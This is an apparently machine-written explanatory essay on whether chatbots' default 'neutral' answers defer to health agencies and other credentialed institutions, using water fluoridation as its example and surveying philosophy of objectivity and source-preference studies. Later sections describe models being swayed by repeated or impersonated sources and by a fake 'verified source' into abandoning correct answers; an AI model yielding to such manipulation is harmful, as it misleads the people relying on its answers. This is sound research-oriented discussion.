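# Whether "neutral" language model defaults encode deference to credentialed institutions

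## The dispute and the terms it needs

When someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini "Should my town add fluoride to its water?", it usually gives a measured answer that relies on health agencies, professional associations and published research. AI companies, critics on the political left and right, and people who see nothing wrong with trusting experts disagree about whether such answers are neutral and whether they need to be.

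Water fluoridation is disputed in the United States. About 72% of people on public water systems receive fluoridated water, according to HealthDay's *Fluoride Quietly Removed From Birmingham Water Years Ago, Officals Face Backlash* (2026), but Utah and Florida have banned the practice and at least 21 states have introduced similar bills. Elsewhere, state and local governments generally decide, and some local officials already use chatbots for government work. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the manager of Kingsland, a city of 20,000, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on water backflow from a one-sentence request, and the council approved the package almost verbatim two weeks later.

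The answer below is a constructed example in the usual balanced style. No actual product wrote it.

> Adding fluoride to drinking water helps prevent tooth decay. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends a level of 0.7 milligrams per litre, which leading medical and dental associations consider safe and effective. Some research links higher exposure, above 1.5 milligrams per litre, to lower IQ in children, but there is not enough evidence to say whether the recommended level has this effect. Claims that fluoridated water causes cancer have no good scientific support. Some residents also object on principle to health additives in a shared water supply. The decision depends on your community's dental needs, its budget and how people weigh a public benefit against individual choice. Your local health department can help you look at the options.

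The answer relies on official bodies where it gives the resident the views of the CDC and the associations without their reasons. It reports those views accurately. The American Academy of Pediatrics does call fluoride at recommended levels safe and effective, and the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs* explains to the public how it protects teeth. But the answer could have given evidence instead. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began fluoridating its water in 1945. Eleven years later, tooth decay among children born after fluoridation began had dropped by more than 60%, according to a federal dental research institute figure cited in Marshall's *The Fluoride Debate Has a Michigan Origin Story You Might Not Know*. With that figure, a reader can ask whether the same drop would follow today, when most people use fluoride toothpaste, rather than only decide whether to trust the associations.

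The constructed answer treats IQ as an open research question and cancer as a closed one, so the resident learns which worry a reasonable neighbour may raise at the town meeting. An answer probably has to draw some such line, but institutions draw it in different places. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children, and, as Marshall reports, found too little data to judge the 0.7 level. The American Academy of Pediatrics lists reduced intelligence alongside cancer among its examples of false claims about fluoridated water. If the constructed answer had followed the Academy, it would have dismissed the concern about IQ as well.

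The answer moves from fact to value at the words "In the end the decision depends on". Everything before the residents' objection concerns what fluoride does, while the closing sentences concern what a town should want and take no side. Officials sometimes divide the matter in the same way. Campbell's *City of Brookhaven discontinues fluoride in water* reports that state health staff told the aldermen of Brookhaven, Mississippi, that the State Board of Health supported fluoridation, then acknowledged that the decision belonged to the aldermen, who voted to stop. Residents often mix the two. The council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 in September 2026 to end fluoridation. Pagel's *Activists Persuade a Small Town in Wisconsin to Stop Adding Fluoride*, a campaigner's own account, quotes a speaker who thought people would rather get their medications from a physician than from politicians.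 This argument about consent also includes a claim that fluoridated water is a medication and a view about whose credentials ought to count.

### Three readings of the answer

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* argues that ChatGPT should be objective by default and help people explore several perspectives. Someone who considers the constructed answer neutral in this sense would point out that it reports the evidence, mentions the objections and leaves the choice to the town.

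Other readers see a class outlook in the answer. The people who staff health agencies, universities and newspapers mostly belong to the professional-managerial class, the salaried and largely degree-holding workers who manage, teach, report or regulate. These readers object that the answer presents this group's habits of trust as if they belonged to no particular group. It describes a resident who distrusts the CDC as someone with a misconception or a principle, but never as someone who might know something.

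Defenders of deference grant that the answer is not neutral, since it gives more weight to some bodies than to others. They think this is justified because a town council cannot run its own toxicology studies, and on most technical questions the institutions are a better guide than anything else available to a resident.

This dispute overlaps with a more familiar one about party politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of giving two political quizzes to seven chatbots. The mainstream chatbots still mostly leaned left when they answered, and the report notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines. Such quizzes record which opinions a model picks from a list. A model could score at the centre and still take every factual claim from government agencies, so a partisan score is weak evidence for or against deference.

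### How a chatbot comes to give an answer

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of human writing. It breaks the text into words and estimates how probable long sequences of words are, which lets it predict what comes next (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*). At this stage the model can continue a passage about fluoride in the style of a dental leaflet or an angry letter to the editor, depending on how the passage begins.

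The next stages, together called post-training, turn this predictor into a system that answers questions. People compare or score the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Farrell and colleagues put the number of human raters in the tens of thousands. Other models now do part of the rating.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a "constitution", and OpenAI has a public Model Spec. Under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", the *Model Spec* (2025) directs the model to answer factual questions from reliable sources, emphasizing the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, the model should give context without taking a stance. When a topic has several sides, it should give the sides attention "proportionately to their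 level of acceptance and evidential support". The constructed fluoride answer follows this pattern closely. The Model Spec passage does not specify which sources count as reliable, or whose acceptance matters when acceptance and evidence conflict.

OpenAI has since revised the document, and it published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the new text, which arranges the guidance around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice.

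Such rules are evidence of what a company intends, but its model does not always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

Two further influences apply only when somebody uses the model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the business's instructions "developer" messages.) In one example in the OpenAI document, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the company acknowledges that the user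 may not know this. A dental insurer and a maker of water filters could likewise use the same model to give the same resident very different advice.

The other is retrieval, in which the product fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model as material for its answer. In OpenAI's ranking of instructions, text that arrives through a tool such as web search has no authority of its own, so instructions on a web page do not bind the model. The page can still supply facts for the answer. Some publishers now structure their pages so that chatbots will pick them up, a practice that KFF's *Officials Amplify Fluoride Concerns as Federal Review and State Restrictions Advance* discusses as generative engine optimisation. But controlling the sources does not control everything else about the answer. The Brookings researchers found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's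 social network, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets but still came out on the liberal side of both quizzes.

### Default, credentialed institution, deference

A default answer is the one a model gives when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular stance or style. OpenAI describes its defaults as the model's "best guess" when no one has stated a preference. The model's tone can change with the context of a conversation, but it should stay objective unless explicitly asked not to, even when it can infer what the user would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the October 2026 rules, in which a user who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view.

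A credentialed institution is a body whose authority rests on formal qualifications, office or professional standing, such as a health agency, a university, a medical association or an established newspaper. The definition concerns the source of authority, not accuracy, so a campaign group or a well-read resident does not qualify even when right. Credentialed institutions can also oppose one another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry both qualify, though the academy urged the EPA in *Pediatric Dentists, Children's Health Advocates Sound Alarm* (2026) to pause its fluoride review.

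Deference means giving a claim more weight than its stated evidence justifies because of who makes it. An answer can mention an institution, or agree with one, without deferring to it. If the constructed answer had described the Grand Rapids results and drawn its conclusion from them, it would have agreed with the dentists without deferring to them. It defers if the associations' names make its conclusion firmer than its stated reasons alone would.

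In ordinary conversation these cases are hard to tell apart, because institutions often have the better evidence as well as the better-known names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a way to separate them. They gave models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables were alike except for one value, a date of birth for instance, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers asked which value was right, first with no sources attached and then with a named source behind each table. They defined the model's source preference as the change in the probability that it gave to answer A:

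source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 at first, and 0.65 once A is attributed to a government registry and B to a private individual. Its source preference is then 0.15. There is no true answer the model could have learned, and neither table offers better reasons than the other, so only the source can account for the change. Of the 13 models in the study, 11 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users.

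Other tests bear on deference less directly. According to KFF's summary of a *Lancet Digital Health* study, 20 AI models accepted false medical recommendations 47% of the time when these appeared in hospital discharge notes and 9% when they appeared in Reddit posts. But discharge notes differ from Reddit posts in wording as well as origin, and the models may have responded to the clinical prose. Accuracy tests have a different weakness. In *Are chatbots reliable sources of information regarding fluoride in pediatric dentistry?*, researchers put 23 questions based on dental bodies' guidelines to four chatbots, 28 times each. A high score on such a test shows that a chatbot agrees with the dental bodies, but not whether it weighed the evidence or simply deferred to those bodies.

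The phrase "stated evidence" in the definition matters to the later argument because a source's name can itself be evidence, if sources of that type have usually been right. A defender will say that a model that considers the name is only using all the information it has. The definition allows for this defense, since it uses "deference" to describe the model's behavior without yet calling it a fault.

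### Whether models defer, why they defer, and whether they should

People who argue about default answers often conflate these questions, but each needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can measure whether models defer by attributing the same sentence about fluoride and IQ to the National Toxicology Program in one prompt and to a neighbour's blog in another, then comparing the replies. The results can count against the view that the answers depend only on the evidence. They cannot settle the disagreement between the class critic and the defender of deference, because both expect the models to defer.

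Models' deference to credentialed institutions could come from their pretraining text, their raters, written rules about reliable sources, or a search engine that ranks official pages first, and these explanations call for different remedies. The class criticism is largely a claim about cause, and a preference for institutional sources, however strong, does not establish it. Proving the cause would not show that the deference is bad, either. Raters might trust toxicologists because their friends and colleagues do, and a model that learned this trust from them might give more accurate answers as a result.

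Whether models should defer depends partly on facts, such as how often institutions are right compared with the other sources a person could use, and what a model can do when they disagree. It also depends on what the user is asking. The resident asked whether the town *should* add fluoride. A health agency with a perfect record could tell the council how many cavities to expect with and without fluoride, but that record would give it no special authority on how much the consent of the people who drink the water should count.

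## Can an answer be neutral?

People who call a chatbot's answer neutral may mean that it takes no stance, that it gives each side equal space, that it gives each view space in proportion to its support among experts, or that it judges every claim by the same method whoever benefits. Each meaning leads to a different reply to a resident who asks whether the town should add fluoride to its water. The replies below are invented examples.

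### Four neutral answers about fluoride

An answer with no stance might read:

> Fluoridation means adjusting the amount of fluoride in a public water supply. Whether your town should do it is a decision for residents and their representatives. The health department can explain how to take part.

With equal space for each side:

> Supporters say fluoridation prevents tooth decay and reaches children who rarely see a dentist. Opponents say it may harm children's brains and medicates people without their consent.

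With space in proportion to expert support:

> Medical and dental associations support fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre as a safe way to reduce tooth decay. Some research links fluoride to lower IQ in children, but at higher levels than this.

With the same method for both sides:

> Tooth decay fell by more than 60% in Grand Rapids, but that was before most people used fluoride toothpaste. The evidence of harm to IQ comes from water with more than twice the fluoride your town would use. Both results come from conditions unlike yours, so you can't tell from either how large an effect to expect.

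Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) think developers can only approximate neutrality. Their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, lists several techniques that resemble these answers. "Avoidance", a reply on the topic that skips the question, matches the no-stance answer. "Reasonable pluralism", which presents every reasonable viewpoint, is close to equal space. The proportional rule is familiar from Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the two online encyclopedias, adapts it to define a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" without exaggerating fringe views. Fisher and colleagues also describe "uniform neutrality", under which a system gives roughly the same reply to a question whatever background information comes with it. This requires less than using one method for both sides, since a model could meet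 it by giving everybody the same slanted reply.

These standards conflict. Equal and proportional space are the same only when experts split evenly. If 90% of qualified researchers hold one view, a proportional answer gives that view about nine lines in ten and an equal answer gives it five. The proportional and same-method standards lead to different answers when experts' support does not match the evidence. On fluoride and IQ, where the pediatricians and the toxicologists disagree, a writer following the proportional standard has to decide how much weight to give each body's opinion, while one following the same-method standard looks at the studies.

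Taking no stance implicitly favours the stronger side, as Fisher and colleagues point out. In a town that already fluoridates its water, for example, a resident who learns nothing from the chatbot has no new reason to ask for a change. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) finds the same difficulty in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect could not all be achieved at once. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because educational institutions inevitably bias the social climate. The philosopher Joseph Raz replied to such problems by treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

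Another approach is to use different standards for different questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a test of model behaviour, uses a flowchart to do this. A model that argues a position at the user's request counts as neutral, and a model that refuses fails. On "should" questions, the model has to present the sides without steering, but it also fails if it treats a weakly supported factual claim as equal to a strong one. Both rules apply to the fluoride question, so someone has to decide which of the opponents' points are values that deserve balance and which are factual claims that deserve correction. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about where the lines fall.

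### The view from nowhere

All four answers read as if nobody in particular wrote them. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) examines the human ability to consider the world from "nowhere in particular". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* sets out his account in three steps. First, we realise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, we see that the qualities causing those perceptions also affect other things and exist when nobody perceives them, so they need not resemble their appearance. Third, we try to form a conception of those qualities that doesn't depend on any perspective. A room may feel hot to one visitor and cold to another, but it has one temperature. Likewise, a fluoride concentration of 0.7 milligrams per litre is the same for a dentist and an opponent of fluoridation.

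In his earlier lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), Nagel described objectivity as stepping back from a view so that the view itself becomes part of what one examines. He added that some things are best understood from a less detached standpoint. One of them may be what it is like to drink water that you believe the town has medicated against your will. To be objective in Nagel's sense, a chatbot's answer would also need more than a calm tone. It would have to pass on the health agencies' findings and treat the agencies themselves as part of the subject, with their own histories and interests.

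Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, turned Nagel's phrase into a complaint about American journalism. On his blog PressThink in 2010, he described the view from nowhere as a bid for trust, in which reporters place themselves between two parties and call the midpoint impartial to protect themselves from accusations of bias. A reporter can achieve this kind of detachment just by quoting both sides, while Nagel's kind takes effort and can fail. Rosen thought that journalists earn authority by finding things out, and that they should tell readers what their own perspective is. The equal-space fluoride answer fits his complaint because a writer could produce it without checking any claims.

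Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, a founding essay of feminist philosophy of science, called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". She objected that if nobody can locate the maker of a claim, nobody can hold that person to account for it. She wanted "situated knowledges", whose makers acknowledge the limited place they see from, and she thought that only such partial views could be objective. She also rejected relativism, which she considered a second god trick, a way of "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She thought that the views of people with little power also need critical examination and are not automatically right.

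Language models have revived the idea that Haraway attacked. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that they might offer a "view from everywhere". A model has no class, nationality or childhood, and its training text contains arguments from people of many backgrounds, so its moral judgements might be more impartial than any one person's. Neuman treats this as a hypothesis to test. The paper's rival explanations include that a model averages the opinions in its text, and that it reproduces the standpoint of dominant institutions.

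Sandra Harding (1993) argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak. Researchers tend to notice and remove values they disagree about, but ordinary scientific method has no systematic way to catch values that the whole research community shares. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject, starting from questions that arise in the lives of people the community has marginalized. On fluoride, it is unclear who these people are. Children whose families cannot afford a dentist and residents who distrust official advice could both claim that experts have overlooked them, and their questions favour opposite conclusions. Harding expected such conflicts and asked researchers to think from several lives at once, which is sensible advice for a research programme but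 gives little help with a 150-word reply.

Helen Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that objectivity belongs to communities. Researchers can never choose a theory from data alone, because they need background assumptions to connect the two, and social values can enter through those assumptions. Applying the Grand Rapids figure to a town today, for instance, requires an assumption about toothpaste. Since no mechanical procedure removes all such assumptions, Longino asks whether a community exposes them to effective criticism. She says this requires venues for criticism, members who change their views in response, public standards to which critics can appeal, and a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority.

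Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that this reduces objectivity to agreement about local standards. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, raises the case of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a few scientists who rejected the role of HIV. A community that values criticism seems obliged to hear these dissidents, even when acting on their views would lead to deaths. Longino's conditions partly answer this, because dissidents who never respond to criticism fail them too. A chatbot's answer can pass on the results of criticism among scientists, but a private chat is a poor place for further criticism, because if one resident finds a real flaw in the fluoride answer, other residents will usually still get the flawed version.

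### The argument against the default answer

The critics' case can take the form of a short argument:

1. Everyone who describes something does so from a position.
2. A chatbot's default answer hides the position behind it.
3. That position is the position of credentialed institutions.
4. Therefore the default answer is partial.

The opening premise is true if "position" means that every description includes some details and omits others. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes all models, from weather forecasts to language models, as compressed summaries that leave out most details. Language models also trade accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones, so they may serve small or thinly documented groups worse. But selection alone does not make a statement false or self-serving. A water engineer who reports the fluoride level has chosen to measure fluoride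 and not lead, and the reading can still be correct. If having a position were enough to make an answer partial in a bad sense, the critics' own descriptions would be no better than the chatbot's. The complaint therefore depends on the other premises.

Whether the default answer hides its position depends on what it would have to disclose. The longer constructed answer names the CDC and mentions the associations, so it does not hide its sources, but it omits the rule that selected them and the reason for treating IQ and cancer differently. It also states the dental benefit as fact while attributing the objection about consent to "some residents". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* implies that a model should justify this difference. Neuman describes a related effect of tone, in which a model seems wise because post-training has selected a restrained vocabulary of inclusion and compromise.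 The developer's written rules might explain such choices, but a resident who reads only the answer does not see those rules.

Fisher and colleagues propose labels to remedy this kind of concealment. A chatbot could add, "This answer mostly follows federal health agencies and dental associations." That sentence would end the concealment, but most critics would probably still object, because they also think the agencies have too much influence on the content.

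Their objection therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals, which supports the premise for invented facts. But a model's answer also reflects its training text, its raters and its developer's rules, and the institutions do not share one view. They could still share a rule about who counts as a source. Critics influenced by Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which a dominant group's outlook passes for common sense, would expect to find the institutions' common position in such a rule.

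The conclusion uses "partial" in two senses. If the word means incomplete, the conclusion follows from the opening premise alone and is true of every answer. If it means biased towards a group, the critics still have to show that the position changed the answer in a way the evidence does not justify.

### When an origin counts against a claim

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A dental association may promote fluoridation because its members like the prestige of public health work, and fluoride may still prevent decay. Harding's account supports this point. She insists that true beliefs have social causes just as false ones do, so we cannot tell whether a belief is true just by finding its social cause.

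An origin can still be evidence. Suppose a resident thinks that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an agency endorses 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. The agency's endorsement should raise the resident's confidence to 75%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the resident learns that the agency would also endorse 90% of the false claims, perhaps because its funding depends on the programme. The same calculation gives 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%, which is where the resident started. The discovery removes a reason to believe the claim but isn't evidence against it. The endorsement would count against the claim only if the agency endorsed false claims more often than true ones. Longino similarly argues that scientists who learn that a shared assumption lacks firm support need not abandon it if it fits their data and aims, but should withdraw any excess confidence.

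The class critic and the defender of deference can both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much more often health agencies endorse true claims than false ones. The defender thinks the difference is large, and the critic thinks that shared training, careers and social circles have narrowed it. Harding's argument supports the critic most where a profession has excluded the people most likely to object, because agreement among the remaining members is then weaker evidence.

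Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a genetic fallacy, but that objection is weaker when the criticism concerns which claims an answer includes. Every sentence in an answer about water fluoridation could be true, even if five are about teeth and only one is about consent. The writer's origin is a reasonable place to look for an explanation of that emphasis, since the facts about fluoride do not determine how much a town should care about consent.

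### A procedure that opponents could accept

The test for deference, which swaps the names attached to claims, can also help reveal hidden partiality. Neuman proposes a similar check for moral judgements, which changes the demographic labels but keeps the material circumstances the same. A defender of deference will expect the answer to change with the names, but can say in advance how much a name should count and what record of errors would reduce its weight. A critic can then dispute that rule and check whether the model applies it equally to an agency and a campaign group. If the answer changes with the name and nobody can state a rule that justifies the change, the critics have found hidden partiality.

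Researchers can also measure whether opponents accept an answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral reply by the approval it gets from each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂. They consider only replies for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among these, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. The first condition excludes replies that both sides dislike equally when a better one is available.

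The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT's default replies averaged 0.60 out of 1 from the more conservative side and 0.72 from the more liberal side. When GPT was told to write a short paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. Grok's defaults were about as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on 19 of the 20 issues another reply was rated higher by one side and no lower by the other. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side, and one participant complained that school vouchers did not have two sides.

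Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, so their results are more relevant to the consent question than to the question about fluoride and IQ. People who disagree about policy can also approve of the same factual mistake. The researchers grouped raters by their positions on each issue, which may have little to do with whether they trust official bodies. To test the fluoride answer for this kind of partiality, researchers would have to compare residents who trust health agencies with residents who do not, and ask both groups about the answer and the rule for weighing sources that produced it.

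## How strongly models favour institutional sources

When researchers change only the source named beside a claim, most models favour institutional sources. The size of this preference varies greatly between models, and even repeating a sentence can reverse it.

### Invented facts and invented sources

The source preference that Schuster and colleagues measured is the change in an answer's probability once two conflicting records carry source names. Many models also lean towards an answer because of its position on the page, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model leans towards the first record it reads. When a government registry's record comes first, adding the sources' names raises the probability of the registry's answer from 0.70 to 0.78. When the registry's record comes second, the names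 raise it from 0.30 to 0.48. The source preference is the average of the two changes:

(0.08 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.13

This model favours the registry by 13 percentage points, but the order of the records still affects its answer more than the names do.

The team wrote 7,440 conflicts of this kind about 373 invented subjects. They invented the sources too, so that no real newspaper's reputation could influence the result. A birth date might come from the civil registry of a fictional town, the town's newspaper, a person with a common American name or a social media user. The team tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on these conflicts.

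Every model favoured a record with a named source over one without. When both records had sources, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals, with private people and social media users close together. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, though not all by a wide margin. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government agency's name gave a record an advantage of about 30 percentage points over one with no source, but only 3.4 points over one from a social media user.

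Personal credentials counted for much less. When the researchers called one person "Prof." or "Dr." and the other "Mr." or "Mrs.", most models favoured the academic only slightly. Popularity had a more consistent effect, with all the models favouring newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The newspaper effect disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs. The preference therefore seems to be for organisations and large audiences more than for people with degrees. This fits poorly with the criticism that models defer to a credentialed class as such.

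That conclusion is weakened because the researchers matched the type of agency to the subject. For example, a civil registry vouched for a person's date of birth. A registry records births, so it is more likely than a professor to know a stranger's birthday, and part of the models' preference for government sources may therefore be sensible. This explanation works less well for newspapers, which the models also preferred to individuals.

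Forcing a model to choose could exaggerate its preference, so the team repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of about 12% or less when the records had sources. Three Qwen models and the largest Llama model gave it between 40% and 56%. With this option available, 11 models still ranked the sources as they had before.

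Repetition had a much larger effect. The researchers set one government record against a social media user's record and then printed the user's record twice. All the models switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When the researchers put two users' names on a single copy, the average shift was about 6 points and the models still preferred the government record. If this carries over to retrieval, a false claim copied across several websites could outweigh a correct one on a single agency's page. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

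### Real outlets and journals

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but the names of different real outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would have picked each outlet about half the time. The larger models had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly. The smaller Llama and Qwen models came closer to treating the outlets equally, so the preference may grow with a model's capacity to learn outlets' reputations.

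The wording of the question makes this result more likely. An outlet's name is some evidence of how carefully its reporters checked a story, even when a rival has published the same words.

The results for academic journals suggest that some of this deference depends on whether the journal fits the subject. When Khan and colleagues put the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* on papers about health and medicine, models chose those papers 96% of the time. When the same name was on papers about computer vision, models chose them only 19% of the time. General prestige cannot explain such a large drop, and a careful reader would make a similar distinction. But the models did not always match journals to subjects so well. For papers in computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation, and general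 science journals such as *PNAS* did well in every field.

How strongly a model favours a source also depends on how the source is named. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle on X. This leaves the preference open to impersonation, as the researchers point out, because a dishonest site can copy a trusted name more easily than the work behind it.

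The team then tested models on real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the choices largely followed the name rather than the article. Models that had passed over a right-leaning article often chose the same kind of article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

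Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models could follow other instructions about what to value. In a shopping test, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It seems easier to give a model a new criterion than to make it ignore one it already applies. A resident who wants a chatbot to compare fluoride studies regardless of who published them would probably do better to remove the publishers' names than to ask the chatbot to ignore them.

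### Trustworthiness or politics

The AllSides results look like political bias, but left-leaning and right-leaning outlets may also differ in how reliable people think they are. Peterson (2024) tried to separate the two in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* He told six models from mid-2024 about plans such as promoting a news outlet on social media, then scored each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1). Half the prompts supported the outlet and half opposed it.

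When Peterson looked at ideology alone, outlets further to the right received less praise. Peterson then added reliability scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose raters assess news outlets for accuracy and political lean. In most of the models, reliability predicted praise better than ideology did. Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5 were the main exceptions. Both still praised left-leaning outlets more after adjusting for reliability, and when the study measured ideology with AllSides ratings instead, ideology had a larger effect on Llama-3 than reliability did.

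The influences of political leaning and reliability are hard to separate completely, because outlets at both political extremes tend to have low reliability scores. The scores also depend on human judgement. Ad Fontes gives its highest marks to original reporting that other sources later corroborate, which a defender of deference would consider a good reason to trust an outlet. A critic could reply that the raters may share the outlook of the outlets they rate highly. Answering that objection would require counting how many of each outlet's claims proved true and comparing the models' preferences with that record.

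The study is still useful for the dispute about default answers. If reliability scores account for much of a model's apparent left-wing lean, the model can look partisan on a political test because it favours established newspapers. Making it praise left-wing and right-wing outlets equally would then change its partisan score but not remove its preference for institutions.

### Which sources reach the answer

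These experiments give the model its sources, whereas real products usually retrieve them. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The systems included GPT-4o-mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. The shares below are out of all the sources each system cited or listed.

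| Type of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Government and institutional sites made up roughly 7% to 9% of sources in all three systems. Compared with ordinary search, GPT-4o-mini almost eliminated forums such as Reddit, but it replaced them with encyclopaedias and news rather than government agencies. Its most-cited encyclopaedia was Wikipedia, which appeared in 49% of its answers. Wikipedia is not a credentialed institution, since its volunteers need no qualifications, although they must rely on published sources. For these everyday questions, the preference seems to be more for edited text than for official bodies.

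An answer can cite a source without drawing much on it. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and estimated how far each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, forum pages contributed about 22 percentage points less than the average source, while Wikipedia contributed about 5 points more. An answer that cites Reddit can therefore appear to draw on more varied sources than it does. Government pages also contributed about 4 points less than average in both AI systems tested, which suggests that official status alone does not determine what gets into an answer.

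Page length may account for part of this. Long pages contributed more than short ones, and the researchers found that much of this difference came from their scoring method. A long encyclopaedia article contains many statements that are easy to reuse, whereas a forum thread may contain only one helpful comment. The study did not test whether the forum pages were wrong or merely harder to summarise.

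GPT-4o-mini also used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it didn't. Sources with confident, explanatory prose tended to contribute more to answers. An answer could therefore make an uncertain finding sound more certain than it was, whatever kind of organisation published it.

Models appear to favour some credentialed institutions over others. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) queried three search engines and four AI models on 1,901 recent events in nine countries, varying the user's language and location over 49,207 requests. When users searched from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets returned by search engines were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the AI models. An established newspaper in Lima has much the same kind of standing as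 one in New York, so a general preference for credentials would not explain this gap.

The models may not be the main cause, since countries with more registered websites generally had a larger share of domestic news in both AI search and traditional search engines. For questions about a single country, all four models drew on fewer outlets than the search engines when the question was in English, but Grok drew on more when the question was in the local language. Kerche and colleagues used older systems, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the companies' current search products may return different sources.

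### Newer commercial models

Much of the evidence above comes from small or old models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested more recent ones on trivia and let them answer in their own words. After a model answered a question correctly, they asked it again with a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. They compared this with a note in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and suggested the same wrong answer. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share of wrong answers.

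| Model | Correct answers that became wrong | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

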